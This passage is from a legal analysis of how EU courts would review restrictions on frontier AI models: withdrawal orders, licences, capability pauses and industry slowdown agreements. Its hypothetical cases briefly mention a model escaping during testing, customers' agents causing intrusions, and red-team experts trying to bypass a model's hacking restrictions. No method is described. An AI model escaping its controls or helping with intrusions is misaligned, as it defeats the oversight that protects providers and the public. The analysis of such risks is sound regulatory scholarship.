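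A court would probably uphold this order. The harm comes from agents that European customers use for ordinary work, so removing the model from the EU market would reduce that harm. The Commission's evidence about the version on sale provides the solid factual basis that Kadi II requires, and its case barely relies on the model's high danger rating. The Commission also has an answer to each milder measure the provider proposed. The provider could still argue that the tests do not represent normal use, but it would need data from its own customers to be convincing.

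### An order that would probably fail

In the other variant, no customer's agent has caused an intrusion. The Commission relies on the escape during testing, the provider's "critical" rating and a newspaper interview in which the provider's chief executive called the model frightening. The Commission permanently withdraws the model from the EU without testing it or asking the provider for the results behind the rating.

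The version on sale refuses most hacking requests, and only vetted security companies can use all its functions. The provider submits tests by an outside laboratory, whose experts tried for three weeks to bypass the restriction and failed. The provider also offers to let the AI Office repeat the tests. The Commission replies that companies must prove their products safe, and that a company should not sell something it calls dangerous. Two rivals with similar results on public hacking tests remain on the market, and anyone can download a third model that is nearly as capable.

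A court would probably annul this order. The escape and the rating gave the Commission good reasons to investigate, but they do not show that the model is dangerous in the form available to customers. The Commission also has not explained why vetted access was insufficient, or compared the protection gained with the loss to defenders. The outside laboratory's tests leave open the possibility that someone will get round the restriction, but the provider does not have to rule that out. The Commission needed evidence to rebut those tests, and it had refused the offer that could have produced it.

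The annulment would not mean that the model was safe. If the AI Office then accepted the offer and its experts bypassed the restriction within two days, the Commission could issue a new order on that evidence, at least until the provider repaired the fault.

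## Prior approval or a general slowdown: what the legislature would have to justify

Under the AI Act, the Commission has to build a separate case against each model it wants to restrict. The Parliament and the Council could spare it much of that work by passing a law that bars every model above a certain capability from the EU market until its provider obtains a licence, or until a fixed date. They would then have to justify the law, though courts would review it more leniently than a decision against one company.

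### What EU leaders have proposed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", though not to stop completely. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so.

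Four days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took up the phrase in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament. According to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), she promised to "invite the main frontier labs for a discussion" on how the EU could support the industry's own efforts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, notes that she gave no date and named no companies. She also promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on model evaluation, verification, early warning and security.

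The reports of the speech mention no licence, compulsory pause or limit on training. Business Standard, carrying a Reuters report, wrote that she had backed calls for a "pause", but the words it quotes are about slowing down. The speech also has no legal force. EPRS (2026), the Parliament's research service, describes the address as a way to set out priorities, and the Treaties do not require one.

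Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that von der Leyen's planned EU Kids Act would shift the burden of proof to platforms, which would have to show that they are safe for children. She announced nothing similar for frontier models.

EU leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November. Nobody expected a major decision, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026), although Estonia and Finland called for a common EU response to serious AI incidents. Von der Leyen said afterwards that the AI Act was not perfect and that Europe had to balance innovation against risk, according to Interfax's *Лидеры стран ЕС обсудили в Дублине контроль передовых систем ИИ*. The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as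 AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

In late November, von der Leyen said that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and that "we need to speed up here" (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri* reports that an industrial blueprint she received that day lists certification of AI models among the ways to speed up progress. Certification could develop into a form of prior approval, but the blueprint presents it, alongside simpler rules, as a help to industry. On 3 December she again called for clear rules and human control together with wider use of AI, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have announced a date for the meeting with the laboratories.

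### Hormones in beef

If the EU passed a law requiring licences or a pause, a company would find it hard to overturn. The leading case is Fedesa (C-331/88), decided in 1990. In 1988, the Council had banned farmers from using certain hormones to fatten livestock. Fedesa, a federation of animal-medicine producers, and several companies challenged the British rules that implemented the ban. They argued that the ban had no scientific basis, that it would create a black market in more dangerous substances, and that informing consumers would have been enough.

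The Court of Justice set out the full proportionality test, including the duty to choose the least onerous of several suitable measures. But because the Council had wide discretion in agricultural policy, the Court held that it could strike down the hormone ban only if the ban was "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim. It found that the Council was entitled to think labelling meat would achieve less, and that allowing only natural hormones would not obviously prevent a black market. The Court added that important aims can justify even substantial losses for some traders. It did not decide whether the hormones were dangerous.

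Amazon lost under the same test, and the courts would almost certainly apply it to a law on frontier AI. A challenger would have to show that no reasonable legislature could have chosen the law. But if the law seriously limited a right such as privacy or expression, judges would review it more closely.

A law upheld by the EU courts could still be challenged under world trade rules. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body found that the EU had broken those rules by restricting hormone-treated meat without basing the restrictions on a risk assessment. The United States could raise a similar complaint about a law that mostly kept American models out of Europe, although different trade rules might apply to software and online services.

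The legislature must also be able to show what it knew when it acted. In 2006 the Court annulled a new support scheme for cotton farmers because the Council could not show that it had considered all the relevant facts. The study behind the scheme had left out some labour costs and the effects on the plants that process raw cotton. The Court later annulled the hauliers' duty in the Mobility Package for a similar reason.

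The legislature does not always need a formal impact assessment, though. The Commission proposed stricter firearms rules without one, days after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The Czech Republic challenged the resulting directive and lost in 2019, because the legislature had enough other information to judge whether the rules were proportionate. The EU could therefore legislate quickly after a major AI incident, but it would need more than news reports. It could start with the AI Office's test results and the providers' answers to the Office's questions.

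### Why it is easier to ban a use

Article 5 of the AI Act already bans some uses of AI, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and no EU court appears to have ruled on their validity.

The legislature explained its reasons in the recitals. It banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes. It doubted the science, since people express the same emotion differently, and it noted that employees and pupils are in a weak position to object. It also banned predictions that a person will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits, because the presumption of innocence requires authorities to judge people by what they do.

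The AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places includes a prior approval requirement. Police may use the technology only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, and they normally need permission from a court or an independent authority before each use. In urgent cases they can start first but must ask for permission within 24 hours.

The newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It is unusually easy to justify. An intimate image made without consent violates the person's privacy and dignity as soon as it exists, so the legislature did not have to estimate how many users would later do something harmful with it. The ban also does little harm to society, since nobody has a legitimate need for such a service.

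A ban on the general capability behind these images would be much harder to justify. An image generator that can draw a realistic naked body can help a medical publisher or a painter, and the legislature would have to explain why they should lose it. The problem is more serious for hacking, because defenders would lose the capability too. A ban on a use also lets the provider comply by blocking that use while it keeps selling the rest of the product.

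Bans on uses are weak where the use is already a crime. Someone who intends to attack a power grid, for example, will not be deterred by another prohibition in the AI Act. The argument for restricting a capability is therefore strongest where punishing the misuse afterwards comes too late. To rely on this argument, the legislature would have to show that the capability makes such harm substantially more likely and that safeguards on individual functions are not enough.

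### A licence before release

Suppose a new law requires a provider to obtain a licence from the AI Office before it releases a model above a set capability level. The provider submits its test results and describes its safeguards, and the AI Office has four months to decide.

The law would probably rest on Article 114 TFEU, which allows common rules for the internal market but is not a general power to make products safe. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a ban on most tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertisements on things like café parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade between Member States. But the Court has upheld a complete ban on the sale of snus, a type of oral tobacco, under the same power. Some states had already banned snus, so traders faced different rules. The legislature could give great weight to health when it replaced those rules with a common one.

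A challenger would probably fail by arguing that the AI Act already prevents national rules on frontier models, so no obstacle to the internal market remains. In the firearms case, the Court confirmed that the legislature may adapt common rules to new circumstances or knowledge. The legislature could strengthen its position by making a licence valid in every Member State.

Pesticide law also requires prior approval, but a 2005 judgment on food supplements is a better guide to what a licensing law must contain. An EU directive allowed manufacturers to use only the vitamins and minerals on an approved list. An Advocate General compared the obscure procedure for extending the list to a black box and advised the Court to declare the directive invalid. The Court upheld it, but held that the procedure must be accessible and finish within a reasonable time. The authority may refuse a substance only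 after a full risk assessment based on the most reliable and recent science, and the applicant must be able to challenge a refusal in court.

A licensing law for AI could place the burden of proof on the provider, but the AI Office could not refuse a licence merely because it had not studied the application. If no existing test could satisfy the law's criteria, the licensing requirement would amount to a ban, and the legislature would have to justify it as one.

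For most providers, the law would limit the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16 of the Charter), which courts protect relatively lightly. Freedom of expression (Article 11) might matter more to a developer who wants to publish a model's weights. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes allows authorities to require approval before publication, but it examines such rules with particular care, partly because delay can make information worthless. The freedom of the sciences (Article 13) would be easier to accommodate, since a laboratory could keep experimenting without a licence and the law could let it share a model with other researchers under controlled conditions.

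The law would also have to define when a licence ends. If every update needed a new one, a provider that discovered a faulty safeguard might have to leave it in place while the AI Office considered the repair. A better rule would require a new application only when the model gained significant abilities and exempt urgent security fixes.

The evidence is currently the weakest part of the case. The legislature would have to explain why supervision after release is insufficient, but the Commission has barely begun to use its enforcement powers. Henna Virkkunen told TVN24 that fierce competition creates a risk that companies will sell products they have not tested enough. That is a good reason to consider a licence, but the legislature would want examples of dangerous releases that the existing rules had failed to prevent. The argument is already stronger for models with public weights, because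 no later order can retrieve the copies.

### Whether developers should have to prove safety first

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale make the academic case for licences in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that regulators have too often acted only after AI had harmed people in foreseeable ways, and that victims had little chance of redress. Under their proposal, a company could use a high-risk system only after showing that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction.

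These criteria work best for a system with a defined task. A regulator can measure whether a recruitment tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. It is harder to say whether a general-purpose model is "appropriate", because one customer uses it to translate recipes and another to search for flaws in a bank's software. A licence for frontier models would need criteria that address specific dangers.

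But the underlying argument applies at least as strongly to frontier models. The developer chooses when to release a model, earns money from it and knows most about its faults, while other people bear much of the risk. If the evidence is inconclusive and the possible harm is irreversible, it seems fairer to make the developer wait than to make the public take the chance. Some in the industry have accepted the idea, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told the US Senate in 2023 that a government agency should license the most capable models.

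Opponents point first to the benefits people would lose during the wait. If a company released a new model every six months and the EU took four months to license each one, European customers would have the newest model for only two months in every six. Von der Leyen called access to the most advanced models "paramount for our prosperity" in her November remarks. Delay can also lead to deaths if a model is good at finding medicines or protecting hospitals from attack. The legislature would have to compare those losses with the harm a review might prevent, which depends on how often reviewers would find a serious fault that the company had missed.

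Licensing may also protect established companies from new competitors. If an application cost €10 million, a company with €10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it, but a company with €50 million would spend a fifth. A high capability threshold would reduce this problem, since few small companies can afford to train frontier models. But as training methods improve, a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller developers whose models were no longer exceptional. The law should therefore provide for the threshold to rise.

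The most serious objection is that nobody can prove the absence of risk, however many experts try to misuse a model and fail. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that evaluating them well takes time and expertise. A licensing office would face the same difficulty as the companies.

The law can avoid much of this problem by requiring something a provider can show. For example, it could require that independent experts with full access to the model spend six weeks trying to get help with a biological weapon, and that none of them get usable instructions beyond what they could find elsewhere. This test would miss some dangers, but a provider could pass it and a court could check whether it had. With such a standard, the case for making providers prove safety first is persuasive for the few models whose misuse could kill many people, but much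 weaker for ordinary models. A vague duty to prove a model "safe" would be hard to defend for either kind.

### A pause above a capability threshold

A pause would restrict providers more than a licence would, because even a provider with excellent safeguards would have to wait. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, but the laboratories carried on. A law could try to impose such a pause, either on the release of new models in the EU or their training.

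Article 114 would suit a pause on release, since that governs which products companies may sell in the EU. Using it for a pause on training would be riskier, especially if the pause covered experiments that might never lead to a product. Such a pause, like the ban on tobacco advertising, might do little for trade between Member States. The EU could instead use Article 352 TFEU, which applies when no other provision gives it the power needed to pursue a Treaty objective, but that requires unanimity in the Council and the Parliament's consent.

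The safer legal route would do less about the danger von der Leyen described. She was worried about models that help to build better models, and companies can use those internally without selling them. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports a mixed response to her speech, with sceptical members of the European Parliament noting that most leading developers are outside Europe. A pause limited to the EU market would not stop work in California. The legislature would do better to give the pause a more modest aim, such as letting European hospitals and power companies repair known weaknesses before customers in the EU could use a more capable hacking tool, although attackers outside the EU might already have the model.

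The pause would need to last long enough to achieve something specific. The closest model is a case about MMT, a manganese additive in petrol. In 2009 the EU limited its use until there was a method for testing its risks. Afton Chemical, the producer, challenged the limit, and the Court of Justice upheld it in 2010. The science was uncertain, and the law provided for revising the limit once test results were available. An AI law could similarly pause releases until the AI Office had a reliable test for a named danger, but it should also set a final date so that slow work by the authorities would not prolong the ban.

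Another safeguard, used in financial law, is an expiry date. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, can ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) if it threatens the financial system. Each ban expires after three months unless ESMA renews it. The Court upheld this power in 2014 under Article 114, partly because the legislation set precise conditions. If an AI pause expired in the same way, the authority would have to justify each extension with current evidence.

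The threshold could become outdated during the pause. Suppose a two-year pause covers models trained with more than 10^27 operations, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. A model that needed 2 × 10^27 operations at the start would need only 10^27 a year later, so a provider could release an equally capable model halfway through the pause. Basing the pause on tested capabilities instead would avoid this problem, but it would require the tests that the pause might be meant to allow time to develop.

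A pause on release would restrict business freedom more than a licence would, because the provider could do nothing to end it early. The law could soften this by exempting providers that show their models lack the dangerous capability. Developers who publish weights could invoke Article 11, as they could against a licence. A pause on training would also prevent research, so Article 13 would be a much stronger argument against it. An exemption for safety research would help, but researchers often need to train capable models to study their faults, and a company could describe almost any experiment as safety research.

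The legislature would have to provide evidence that the extra months would make people safer, because several more powerful models might arrive on the day the pause ended, with Europe no better prepared. A challenger could quote von der Leyen's call to speed up on frontier models, though the legislature could answer that building European models is compatible with delaying the most dangerous releases.

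A short pause on release, with a clear purpose and an end date, would probably survive a challenge under Fedesa. An open-ended pause on training probably would not, because its legal basis is doubtful and it would restrict research without reaching most of the laboratories concerned.

### A slowdown agreed between companies

The companies might prefer to slow down by agreement, and Amodei has asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that rivals can coordinate on safety. An American waiver would not bind the EU. Article 101(1) TFEU prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development, and in 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission would have to prove that an AI slowdown restricted competition. The companies could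 then claim the exemption in Article 101(3), but the EU's 2003 competition regulation would require them to prove all four of the exemption's conditions: that the agreement improved products or promoted technical or economic progress, for example by making models safer; that consumers received a fair share of the benefit; that the restriction was indispensable; and that enough competition remained in the market. Indispensability would probably be the hardest to prove, because the Commission could ask why they had not just shared test methods and information about attacks while each decided its own release dates. The companies could reply that none of them could slow down alone without falling behind, but they would need evidence, such as internal records of releases brought forward because of a rival. An invitation from von der Leyen to discuss pacing would not exempt them. A law that required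 the slowdown and left them no choice would largely remove the problem, but the legislature would then have to justify the law.
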